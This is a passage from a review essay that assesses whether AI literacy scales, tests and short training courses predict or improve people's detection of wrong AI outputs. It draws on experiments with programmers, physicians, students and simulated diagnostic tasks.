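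Self-ratings can be wrong because people don't account for topics they have never heard of, and because they compare themselves with those around them. A data scientist surrounded by specialists might rate herself a 6, while the keenest chatbot user in a small office rates himself an 8. MAILS does little to prevent this because its scale defines only 0 and 10.

The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Carolus and colleagues found that people who rated their AI literacy higher had more positive attitudes to AI, with a correlation of 0.47. Tully and colleagues used objective tests and mostly found that people who scored higher were less keen to use AI. The results do not strictly conflict, because attitudes to AI and willingness to use it are different things. But a reader who saw only "AI literacy" in both papers could easily conclude that one of them was wrong.

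### When a self-rating is the right measure

Carolus and colleagues chose self-ratings even though they knew that tests are more objective. They relied on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people act on their intentions, and that their intentions depend partly on how capable they feel. A nurse who feels unable to use an AI tool may avoid it or give up after the first problem, however much she knows. A hospital that wants to predict which nurses will adopt the tool may therefore find it more useful to ask how capable they feel than to test their knowledge.

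Verí makes a similar point. A self-rating is appropriate for measuring confidence, such as when a trainer wants to know whether staff feel ready to use a system. It becomes a problem when an employer treats it as proof of skill.

Confidence could matter to oversight too, because overseers have to be willing to overrule the system. In the heart-sound trial, doctors and students became less confident in their own answers and gave up some that were right. But high confidence could also lead people to trust their impression of an output and skip the check. Self-ratings might therefore predict how often people check or how readily they reject an output, without predicting how well they tell good outputs from bad.

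People may also be better at reporting what they do than at judging how good they are at it. Verí describes the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, on which people report how they verify and reflect on AI outputs. Scores on this scale predicted accuracy in a fact-checking task, so the weak results for MAILS don't justify dismissing every questionnaire. "I usually open the sources that a chatbot cites" is more specific than "I can evaluate AI", and a researcher can compare it with a record of what the person opened.

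### What the questions leave out

Objective tests solve the problem of self-assessment, but most measure knowledge about AI, not how people check it. Of the 20 questions in GLAT, eight concern concepts, three concern use, four concern evaluation and five concern ethics. Only two are about how to verify what a language model has written, and neither includes a source to check it against.

Eight AICOS questions test whether people can tell if a product uses AI. This area is called "Detect AI", which can be mistaken for detecting AI's errors. Someone could answer all eight correctly by knowing, for example, that a spam filter uses AI and a pocket calculator does not, and still fail to notice an invented reference.

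Verí classified 20 instruments by content, counting the long and short forms of some instruments as one. The list includes measures of trust, reliance and teamwork as well as literacy scales.

| Content | Instruments with strong coverage (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and use of AI | 14 |
| Checking and questioning AI's claims | 6 |
| How far people rely on AI | 1 |
| Controlling AI agents | 0 |

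Four of the six measures with strong coverage of checking rely mainly on self-report. A fifth tests knowledge of how to judge information from AI. Only the sixth, an assessment from a US Navy robotics training programme, scored people on a realistic work task. Verí made these judgments alone, and another reviewer might classify some measures differently, but reclassifying a few borderline cases would not change the overall emphasis on knowledge.

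The GLAT question about the research summary shows how much this leaves unmeasured. The chatbot's summary says that more screen time goes with shorter attention spans in children aged 8 to 12. A test-taker can choose "check it against the paper" in a few seconds, but doing so means finding the paper, reading the methods and results, and noticing if, say, the children were younger or the effect disappeared after adjustment for family income. That requires some knowledge of statistics, as well as enough time and patience.

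Test developers have practical reasons for leaving such tasks out. A computer can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers at once, and everyone gets the same questions. A realistic checking task takes longer, and its results depend on how well people know the subject. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge is often only weakly related to behaviour, and suggest adding practical tasks to AICOS.

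The standard way of choosing items may also exclude such tasks. Jin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both dropped questions whose answers agreed poorly with the rest of the test. This makes sense if every question should measure the same thing. But if finding errors is largely a separate skill from knowing about AI, people who are good at one would often do badly on the other, and the error-finding questions would agree poorly with the total. Developers who followed the usual rules would then remove the questions most useful to an employer looking for overseers, and the alpha of the remaining test would go up.

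## Do people who score higher catch more wrong outputs?

An AI literacy test with no error-finding questions could still predict who finds errors, if the people who know most about AI also check its work best. Few researchers have tested this directly. In the most relevant experiment, programmers with higher AI literacy took less advice from an AI system, and the difference was largest for bad advice. This does not prove that they were better at telling good advice from bad, because people who are just more suspicious can show the same pattern. Other researchers have measured checking habits, the quality of work done with a chatbot, or confidence, with mixed results.

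### Programmers and invented column names

Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, studied how programmers respond to bad coding advice. They committed to their predictions and analysis before collecting any data, so they could not quietly pick the analysis that gave the most striking result. For that reason, the study deserves more weight than most in this field. The journal *Business & Information Systems Engineering* reviewed the plan and accepted it on 16 January 2025, according to its *Registered Reports* page. The journal version appeared in 2026.

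The protocol for *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* describes three short Python programming tasks. In each, participants wrote their own code, saw a suggestion from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and could then revise their code. They learned only afterwards how many of five automated tests each piece of code had passed. Everyone got a good suggestion in the first task, a warm-up, and in the third. In the second, one group got a good suggestion and the other a bad one.

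The bad suggestions used column names that were not in the data file, a typical AI error. Copilot could read the participant's code but not the file, so it guessed the names. In one task, participants had to remove rows with missing values, and the bad suggestion included columns such as "Industry" and "Sector" that the file did not have. Participants had a picture of the data, so they could catch the error by comparing the suggested names with those in the picture.

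Leffrang and colleagues predicted that people would take less bad advice than good, and that seeing a bad suggestion would make them take less of the good advice that followed. They expected programmers with higher AI literacy to take less advice overall and to be especially unlikely to take bad advice. But they expected these programmers to recover faster, taking more of the good advice in the third task than other people who had seen the bad suggestion.

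This last prediction comes from research on correspondence bias, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character and overlook their circumstances. A programmer who knows that Copilot couldn't see the file can attribute a bad suggestion to the missing information and judge the next one on its merits, while a programmer who doesn't know this may conclude that Copilot is bad at programming. If the prediction were right, AI literacy would not only make people more suspicious but also help them judge an AI fairly after an error caused by missing information.

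The researchers chose a scale that Weber, Pinski and Baum designed in 2023 to measure AI literacy objectively. They planned to recruit 550 people in the United States who said they could program, and to adjust for how well each person's first attempts worked. That adjustment matters because good programmers may both know more about AI and spot more faulty code.

In the final sample of 542, people with higher AI literacy took less advice, "especially while receiving bad advice, but not exclusively". In the doctoral dissertation *Imperfections of Machine Learning*, which includes the experiment, Leffrang (2025) calls this mistrust beneficial when the advice is bad and potentially harmful when it is good. Neither work highlights the faster recovery among its findings.

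Leffrang and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect an effect accounting for about 2% of the variation in advice-taking. An effect that small could be real but help an employer little in choosing between two candidates.

The direction of this result fits other results from objective tests. Tully and colleagues mostly found that people who knew more about AI were less keen to use it. Verí describes a study of 800 adults in Israel in which people who knew more about how to judge AI's claims, and about AI's place in society, trusted generative AI less. People who score higher on tests of AI knowledge seem fairly consistently warier of AI, but it is much less clear whether they are warier of the outputs that are wrong.

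### Why taking less bad advice may not mean spotting it

Leffrang and colleagues measured how far people followed a suggestion with a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (difference between first and final code) ÷ (difference between first code and suggestion)

They averaged three measures of the difference, based on characters, words and meaning. A weight of zero means that the participant changed nothing, and a weight of one means that the participant fully adopted the suggestion. If a participant's first version differs from the suggestion by 40 characters and the participant then changes 10 characters, the weight on the character measure is 0.25.

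This formula is imperfect for code because it counts every change, even those that bring the code no closer to the suggestion. A programmer who reads a bad suggestion, notices a mistake of their own and changes 10 characters to fix it also gets 0.25. So does one who copies the correct part of a bad suggestion and leaves out the invented columns. Both oversaw the AI well, but the formula counts them as taking bad advice. The researchers also planned to check their results using the performance of the final code, which is closer to what an employer cares about.

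Even with a perfect measure of advice-taking, finding that people took less advice, especially less bad advice, would not prove that they were better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, because a lower threshold for rejecting suggestions can produce the same pattern. In the invented example below, programmers either accept or reject each suggestion.

| | Less AI-literate group | More AI-literate group |
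|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions accepted | 95% | 90% |
| Bad suggestions accepted | 84% | 74% |
| d′ | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The more literate group accepts good advice 5 percentage points less often and bad advice 10 points less often, yet it is no better at telling the two apart. This group rejects suggestions at a lower level of suspicion. Few good suggestions arouse suspicion near that level, but more of the bad ones do, so lowering the threshold adds more rejections of bad advice than of good.

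The interpretation therefore depends on how much advice people were already accepting. If the less literate group had accepted only half of the good suggestions, a rise in suspicion alone would have reduced acceptance of good advice more than of bad, so a larger fall for bad advice would be evidence of greater skill at telling good advice from bad. We also can't calculate a d′ for each programmer, because nobody saw more than one bad suggestion.

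The planned analysis also adjusted for trust in AI, which participants rated after the tasks. If AI literacy makes people trust AI less, and people who trust AI less take less advice, this adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. They planned to report whether the results changed without the adjustments.

Greater suspicion does not reliably improve decisions. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify geometric shapes with advice from an AI system that got worse during the experiment. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318, the German research centre where Peters and Scharlau work.

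Leffrang and colleagues base their predictions partly on a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which clinicians who said they were unfamiliar with AI were seven times as likely as others to choose treatments that matched an AI's recommendations. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because a clinician who agrees with the AI may be relying on it too much or following good advice. We therefore can't tell from the number of agreements who would catch an error.

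### People who say they check

Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, came closer to measuring error detection but did not test knowledge of AI. Their 13-item questionnaire, the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, measures how much people want to understand how AI works, as well as their habits of verifying and reflecting, so people can score high on wanting to understand AI without understanding it yet.

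In the last of six studies, 191 adults judged 12 statements in a chat window that ran on GPT-4o as "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". Six were true and six were false. Half of the statements came with a working link to a relevant page, and the rest had no link, a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. The researchers randomized which statements got which kind of link.

People who scored one point higher on the scale were on average 6.9 percentage points more accurate, which is a little under one more statement judged correctly out of 12. The scale accounted for 6% of the variation in accuracy, a correlation of about 0.25. If two participants were picked at random, the higher scorer would also be the more accurate one about 58% of the time.

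Suspicion alone could not have raised anyone's accuracy, because half of the statements were true. Someone who answered "incorrect" to everything would score 50%, the same as someone who answered "correct" to everything.

Decisiveness could explain the 6.9-point difference, because Lau and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. If two people each know the answers to six of the twelve statements, one who answers "unsure" to the rest scores 50%, while one who guesses scores 75% on average, despite being no better at telling true from false. Each guess in place of an "unsure" adds half a correct answer on average, so guessing on fewer than two more statements would account for the whole difference.

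On statements with a relevant link, people who scored a point higher on the scale answered "unsure" about 3.5 percentage points less often and were correct about 3.5 points more often. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the first came close. Guessing instead of answering "unsure" would produce about half of the gain in accuracy.

The scale predicted accuracy much better when there was no relevant link. In that case, each extra point was associated with accuracy 10.3 percentage points higher. Lau and colleagues think high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, even though the instructions said they didn't need other tools. If so, they did what an overseer needs to do. But high scorers may have already known more of the answers, and ten participants said they had relied on memory or prior knowledge. The analysis did not adjust for general knowledge, which was strongly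 related to AI literacy among Tully and colleagues' online workers.

Participants' reports of how often they checked only weakly support the explanation, since the questionnaire about checking habits accounted for just 2% of the variation in those reports. Still, the questionnaire did predict reported checking, whereas literacy about chatbots did not predict verification in *The Decision to Verify*. Habits may predict checking better than knowledge does, but two studies are not enough to establish this.

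### Better work with a chatbot

The best evidence that a knowledge test predicts performance better than a self-rating comes from a study of GLAT, the 20-question test of generative AI literacy. Jin and colleagues gave 83 students the test and a self-rating scale on ChatGPT, then had them do tasks with a chatbot's help. They compared how well each score predicted performance, adjusting for baseline performance and for visualisation literacy, the ability to read charts and graphs.

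Students whose GLAT scores were one standard deviation higher did 0.22 standard deviations better on the tasks. The self-ratings did not predict better performance, and Verí notes that their coefficient was negative and not statistically significant. This result is a reason for employers to give applicants a short test rather than ask them how good they are with chatbots.

Visualisation literacy was a stronger predictor than GLAT, at 0.32. People who put task expertise first would expect this, but with only 83 students each estimate could easily be off by 0.2, so the ranking is uncertain. Each effect applies among students who score equally on the other measure, so knowing about generative AI seems to have helped students as well as skill with charts.

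The study does not isolate error detection. Students who do well with a chatbot may ask clearer questions, understand its answers better or catch more of its mistakes. As in the chest X-ray study, when the system is usually right, overall performance depends mostly on how people use its good answers. A test could therefore predict overall performance well but be almost useless for predicting who notices the errors.

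*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) compares how well two versions of a literacy test and a task from a competition reflect what people can do. Verí's review cites the result as evidence that a realistic scenario can reveal applied AI literacy that generic tests miss.

The choice of outcome can make careful users look worse. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 students at an American university. Self-reported AI literacy was related to how students relied on chatbots, while their beliefs about the value and difficulty of using AI were related to how much they relied on them. The students who used AI most deliberately and critically had the lowest outcome scores. Hossain attributes this to the outcome questions, which asked what students had achieved by using AI, so students who wrote more themselves scored lower.

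### High self-ratings and overestimated results

An overseer who wrongly believes that the work is correct has no reason to check it again. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with the help of AI. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. In particular, participants with more technical knowledge were more confident but less precise.

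This result may come from how Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy. They used SNAIL, on which people rate themselves. Some people rate themselves highly on everything, and they would report both a good understanding of AI and a good score on the logic problems. That tendency could produce the result even if real knowledge of AI had no effect on self-assessment. If the result does reflect real knowledge, it would count against the view that knowing about AI makes someone a better overseer, because people who know how chatbots fail should be quicker to doubt an answer from one.

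People who overestimate their scores also don't necessarily miss more errors. One person might correct five of the AI's mistakes and believe they got 19 problems right when they got 16. Another might correct none and accurately guess that they got 11. The first person is better at oversight, even though they judge their own performance less accurately. The study is therefore more useful as a warning about relying on confident people's assurances than as evidence about who catches wrong outputs.

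### AI background and technical expertise

In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024), over-reliance occurred mainly among people with a moderate AI background. The participants were adults in nine countries with AI industries of different sizes, a far more varied group than in the other studies.

Horowitz and Kahn's measure of background combined knowledge of AI with familiarity and experience, so it can't show whether the highest scorers did better because they understood AI, because they had used it, or because they were well educated in general. Experience that earned a high score when the data were collected may also be common now, so the people most prone to over-reliance today could have a different background.

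The most relevant study of people with technical training, *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan et al., 2021), compared how people with and without an AI background perceived robots that explained their actions in different ways. Some explanations gave reasons in plain language, and others consisted of numbers. Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted, but for different reasons. People without an AI background tended to see numbers as a sign of intelligence, while people with one tended to assume the numbers would help them work out what the robot was doing, even when they couldn't interpret them.

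Leffrang and colleagues cite Ehsan and colleagues' paper as evidence that people with a limited understanding of AI overestimate its intelligence. The paper supports that claim, but it also shows that technical training can give people a different reason to trust a system too much. An engineer may treat a confidence score of 0.97 as a measurement, although the system may produce equally high scores when it is wrong. Ehsan and colleagues studied perceptions and did not count the errors people caught, so their work identifies a way AI expertise could mislead an overseer but does not show how often this happens.

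### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing results about different things.

| Study | Measure of AI knowledge | Wrong outputs | What the result could reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leffrang and colleagues | Objective scale | At most one per person | More suspicion, better discrimination or both |
| Lau and colleagues | Self-reported habits and attitudes | Half of the statements | Better discrimination or fewer "unsure" answers |
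| Jin and colleagues | Objective test | No separate score for catching them | Better use of a chatbot |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rating | The AI's own mistakes | Less accurate self-assessment |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Index of knowledge, familiarity and experience | Some of the advice | A change in reliance |
| Ehsan and colleagues | Having an AI background or not | No score for catching them | Different reasons for trust |

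Some studies of reliance on AI have no wrong outputs to catch. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people to choose among AI advisors for everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Participants rejected every advisor 12% of the time when choosing one to consult, and 38% of the time when choosing one to act on their behalf. Because the dilemmas had no right answers, the study could not have shown whether people with higher AI literacy are better at catching errors. Its main results compare advisors and the roles people would give them, not people with different levels of AI knowledge.

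The gap between self-ratings and tests matters even more. Suppose tested knowledge of AI correlated with d′ at 0.3, and self-ratings were related to d′ only through knowledge. Given Verí's estimate of 0.055 for the correlation between self-ratings and test scores, self-ratings would correlate with d′ at less than 0.02. Researchers would need about 85 people to have a good chance of detecting the link with tested knowledge, and nearly 30,000 to detect the link with self-ratings. So when a study of a few hundred people finds that self-rated AI literacy predicts something, the cause is probably confidence, habits or another trait the questionnaire picks up, not knowledge.

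A study's result could also reverse depending on how much its participants already know about AI. If reliance rises and then falls as people learn about AI, as Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest, more knowledge would increase reliance among beginners and reduce it among programmers. That would fit Leffrang and colleagues' result. But another experiment in Leffrang's dissertation found the opposite curve. When 115 people estimated footballers' market values with an algorithm's help, those with low and high statistical literacy took more advice than those in between. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the sample was small and statistical literacy is not the same as AI literacy, but it does make it risky to assume that any one curve holds across tasks.

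Finally, studies differ in how often the AI is wrong, which can change how useful AI literacy appears even if people's abilities are the same across studies. In the invented example of the programmers, the more literate group rejected 10 percentage points more of the bad suggestions and 5 points more of the good ones. If half of the suggestions are bad, this group makes 2.5 more correct decisions per 100 than the less literate group. If only 10% are bad, it makes 3.5 fewer. Researchers who plant errors in half of the outputs would therefore conclude that AI-literate people are better overseers, and an office whose AI is wrong 10% of the time would conclude the opposite. The office should still prefer the more literate group if missing a bad suggestion does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

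## Does AI literacy training reduce the errors people accept?

Most of the studies so far compared people who already differed in what they knew about AI. The few experiments that taught some people about AI and compared them with others suggest that short lessons mainly make people reject more AI outputs, whether right or wrong. Warnings have sometimes led people to accept fewer wrong outputs without making them reject more correct ones, but only in a task that people could easily do without AI.

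### Physicians with 20 hours of training

The longest course was 20 hours of AI literacy training for physicians in Pakistan. Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians who had completed it for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial's registration, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, required the training to include hands-on practice.

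The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Qazi and colleagues randomly chose 22 physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other 22 received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. Three doctors then marked the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received, giving credit for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

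Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice in half their cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all the harm came from the cases with flawed advice, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

Bad advice therefore still misled physicians who had completed twenty hours of training. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points over the six cases, or they might have lost 28, which would mean the training halved the harm.

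It is also unclear how far the wrong advice misled anyone. In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians in Pakistan diagnosed similar written cases either with a language model or with conventional resources only. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Having no AI advice thus lowered trained physicians' scores per case about as much as having flawed advice did, so the flawed recommendations may have done little more than fail to help. This comparison is rough because the two trials had different participants. Measuring how far the flawed advice misled physicians would require a group working on the same cases without AI.

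The answer affects what a hospital should teach. Physicians who knew the right diagnosis but accepted ChatGPT's wrong one need to learn when to doubt ChatGPT, while those who could not have reached the diagnosis alone need to learn more medicine.

The paper on the earlier trial ends with a call for AI education, but that trial too had no untrained group, so it tested the benefit of having a language model without testing the benefit of learning about one. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even after training they must have passed over some of its good answers.

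### Short lessons and greater suspicion

Puppart and Aru (2025) did include a control group in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. Seventeen read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The other 19 read the same introduction, followed by an explanation of how the model predicts text, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. They spent about four minutes reading.

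The students then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Four answers were right and four were wrong.

Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so it does not rule out a useful benefit. There was clearer evidence of harm, as students who had read the lesson rejected 36.8% of the right answers, while the others rejected 19.1%. Over the eight puzzles, students who had read the lesson made an average of about 3.4 mistakes in deciding whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and the others made 3.0.

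The design may have exaggerated the harm. Students had to say whether they would use ChatGPT's answer before giving their own, and Puppart and Aru removed it from the options for anyone who declined. Some students may have declined because they wanted to solve the puzzle themselves, which is a sensible way to check an answer. When ChatGPT was right, these students would have counted as rejecting a right answer even if their own working led to the same one.

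But most of these students could not check the answers well. When they rejected a wrong answer, they picked the right one from the four remaining options in 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Taking more time did not clearly help either. Students who spent longer on wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but those who spent longer on right answers rejected more of them (0.35).

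A more interactive lesson also made people harder to persuade, but the study did not show that they had become more discerning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial in which people act out a language model's training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers and choosing the response that earns a higher reward. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI, which makes this a fairer test of the effect of learning how models work than a comparison with no lesson.

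Afterwards, 274 participants met an AI agent that tried to influence them. Depending on the scenario, it asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended a hotel. The tutorial lowered the agent's odds of success by 42%. For example, if the agent would have persuaded 40% of people without the tutorial, it would persuade about 28% of people who had taken it.

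Resisting an agent that begs for money is useful, but donating to a children's charity is not a mistake. The agent succeeded less often in all three scenarios, so the result looks more like greater reluctance to pay in general than better judgment about which requests deserve money. One hint of better judgment is that, among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 on average, against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43, against $61). But the tutorial also changed who paid, so these differences may not reflect better judgment.

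Participants also rated their own AI literacy higher after the tutorial (55 out of 70, compared with 51). Fan and colleagues used a short version of MAILS, which relies on self-ratings, so the gain may be in confidence rather than knowledge.

Some older experiments were more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text, which told people that a model performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from, reduced over-reliance. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru's own text was about as long as that one, so brevity alone does not explain why it failed.

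Pinski and colleagues found in 2023 that knowledge of AI improved how people delegated tasks to it but made them less willing to use it in future. Delegating well is a different skill from checking the results, so a manager may know which reports to assign to a chatbot and still miss the mistakes in them.

### Practice in a French school

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for students aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The students heard how language models write and why they make mistakes, and discussed common problems in the models' answers. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer from a chatbot, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

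Two days later the students did six science exercises with a chatbot's help. Each exercise came with a suggested prompt, but the students did not know that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Clerc and colleagues compared 76 students who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
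| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| d′ for telling complete prompts from incomplete ones | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Average score on the exercises (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The largest change was that students from the workshop were about twice as likely to ask follow-up questions when a vague prompt had probably produced a poor answer. They also distinguished more sharply between the chatbot's answers to complete and incomplete prompts when judging whether those answers were correct, which is the study's closest measure of error detection. The difference in d′ could be due to chance, and it concerns prompts, which the students saw before the chatbot had answered.

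Unnecessary rejection also did less damage after the workshop. Students who had not attended scored about 4 points lower when they replaced a complete prompt than when they used it, probably because their own version left something out. Students who had attended scored no lower when they replaced one. An overseer who can write a good replacement can reject more with less risk. For example, a supervisor who rejects a sound letter from a chatbot loses only time if they write well, but may send a worse letter if they don't.

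These results are promising, but the workshop may not be their only cause. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual students at random, and did not measure science ability beforehand. Classmates share teachers and lessons, so 116 students in a few classes provide less evidence than 116 students assigned separately, and the analysis did not account for this. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the exercises. If they were less keen than those who returned for them, their absence would have made the workshop seem more effective.

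Students' ratings of themselves were almost uncorrelated with their scores on the exercises. The correlation was 0.01 for a questionnaire about generative AI and 0.04 for one about how they monitor their own thinking.

### Warnings about the system in use

A warning takes a few seconds and reaches people just before they start work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings with 616 people. Participants pretended to be doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. They only had to see which colour was more common.

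A simulated AI system suggested a diagnosis for 60 samples. It was wrong on ten, all of which had the same 60/40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the system.

In the first experiment, participants who read that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong accepted 13% of the wrong suggestions. Those who read that 80% were correct accepted 20%, and those who received no figure accepted 29%. The clearest difference was between the first and last groups, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. Vicente and Matute recommend that developers state a system's error rate instead of its accuracy. This advice is harmless, but the difference between the error-rate and accuracy groups was not statistically significant.

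Participants who received no figure estimated afterwards that the system had been wrong 22% of the time, when the true rate was 17%. Their estimate was the most accurate of the three groups, yet they followed the system's mistakes more often than the other two groups did.

The second experiment used a general message that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. People who read it accepted 17% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 30% for those who did not. But when Vicente and Matute repeated this in the third experiment, the figures were 32% and 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. The average effect across the two experiments, weighted by precision, is a reduction of about 9 percentage points, plus or minus about 7. The message therefore probably helps a little, but people who read it in the third experiment still made far more errors than those who worked without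 AI, who misclassified only 4% of the same samples.

The warning may also have a delayed benefit. In the third experiment, after the system was turned off, participants who had used it without a warning still got 24% of these samples wrong, as if they had learned its mistake. Those who had read the warning got 15% wrong, and those who had never had AI advice got 6% wrong. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection, because only the unwarned participants did significantly worse than those who had never had advice. However, the warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion.

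Peters and Scharlau's experiments on scepticism, reported in *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), produced almost no change. Some of the 131 participants sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to learn, and the others judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. Each person did the task alone in one session and with simulated AI advice in another. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, before returning to 90%.

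Both groups read that the system was good but made some errors. One group also read that people can often spot such errors, that human intuition is a useful sign of them, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. This group accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% for the other group, and rejected 15% of the right advice, compared with 14%.

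AI improved performance on the task slightly less for people urged to be sceptical (by 0.85 in d′) than for the others (0.89). The sceptical instruction did better in only one of the four versions of the experiment. Peters and Scharlau present this as a tendency for scepticism to do harm, but the difference is so small that "no effect" describes it better. Everyone had read that the system made errors, so the experiment tested whether a stronger warning adds anything to a mild one, not whether warnings work at all.

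### Why some interventions helped

The results are easier to reconcile when we consider how difficult the tasks were. The table gives d′, a measure of how well participants told wrong advice from right, calculated from the group averages. The figures for Vicente and Matute are imprecise because their participants hardly ever rejected right advice.

| Intervention | d′ with it | d′ without it | How well people could do the task alone |
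|---|---|---|---|
| Short AI lesson (Puppart and Aru) | 0.4 | 0.7 | Close to guessing after they rejected a wrong answer |
| Instruction to be sceptical (Peters and Scharlau) | 1.2 | 1.2 | Roughly 68% correct |
| "20% wrong" (Vicente and Matute, first experiment) | 3.3 | 2.9 | At least 94% correct in earlier studies |
| General warning (second experiment) | 3.1 | 2.8 | At least 94% correct in earlier studies |
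| General warning (third experiment) | 2.7 | 2.8 | 96% correct on the samples the AI got wrong |

In Vicente and Matute's first two experiments, people who read a warning caught more wrong suggestions and still rejected fewer than 2% of the right ones. They could usually tell whether a suggestion was right by looking at the sample again. The Estonian students had no such way to check ChatGPT's answers. Once they doubted ChatGPT, many could not work out whether the doubt was justified, so they rejected right answers as well as wrong ones.

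If this explanation is correct, the effect of AI literacy training depends on task expertise, and vice versa. The same course might help a hospital's senior radiologists detect more errors but only make its medical students more nervous.

The explanation is tentative because the studies it rests on differ in many other ways. It also does not account for Vicente and Matute's third experiment, in which the task was just as easy but the warning made little difference while the system was on. Being able to check the system's output seems necessary, but people also have to actually check it.

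Under the failure-modes argument, more specific information about errors should help because people then know where to look. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend lessons that correct particular misconceptions, such as the belief that a chatbot's explanation reliably shows how it reached its answer. They also point out that most people can't interpret a benchmark score of 85%, and suggest giving them plain summaries of how a model is likely to behave.

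None of the warnings in these experiments was specific in that way. Telling participants that 20% of suggestions were wrong didn't tell them which ones to check, and it reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 points, about as much as the general message did in the second experiment (12 points). The system's mistakes all involved one mix of colours, so a warning to double-check samples with nearly equal numbers of dark and light cells might have helped much more.

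Practice may explain the French workshop's better results. The students practiced judging a chatbot's answer and asking again, then did the same in the test on different subject matter. Transfer theory predicts some benefit from that overlap. But the workshop was also about 30 times as long as the Estonian lesson, and the physicians in Pakistan had hands-on practice too, yet errors still affected them.

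Timing does not explain why some interventions worked and others failed, since Vicente and Matute's warnings, Peters and Scharlau's instruction and the Estonian lesson all came immediately before the task. Repetition might matter more. Peters and Scharlau mention a study in which a disclaimer reduced over-reliance, and suggest that it worked because it stayed on screen throughout. Puppart and Aru report that explicit reminders to verify also reduced over-reliance in Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). With a reminder beside each answer, people don't have to remember a lesson while they are busy. But they may stop noticing the reminder after a few weeks, and these experiments were too short to show whether they do.

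These experiments were also too short to show how long the effects of any lesson last. Clerc and colleagues waited two days before testing their students. In the experiments with the Estonian lesson, the tutorial and the warnings, people started the task almost at once. Employers who train staff once a year are relying on the effects lasting for months, which none of these experiments tested.

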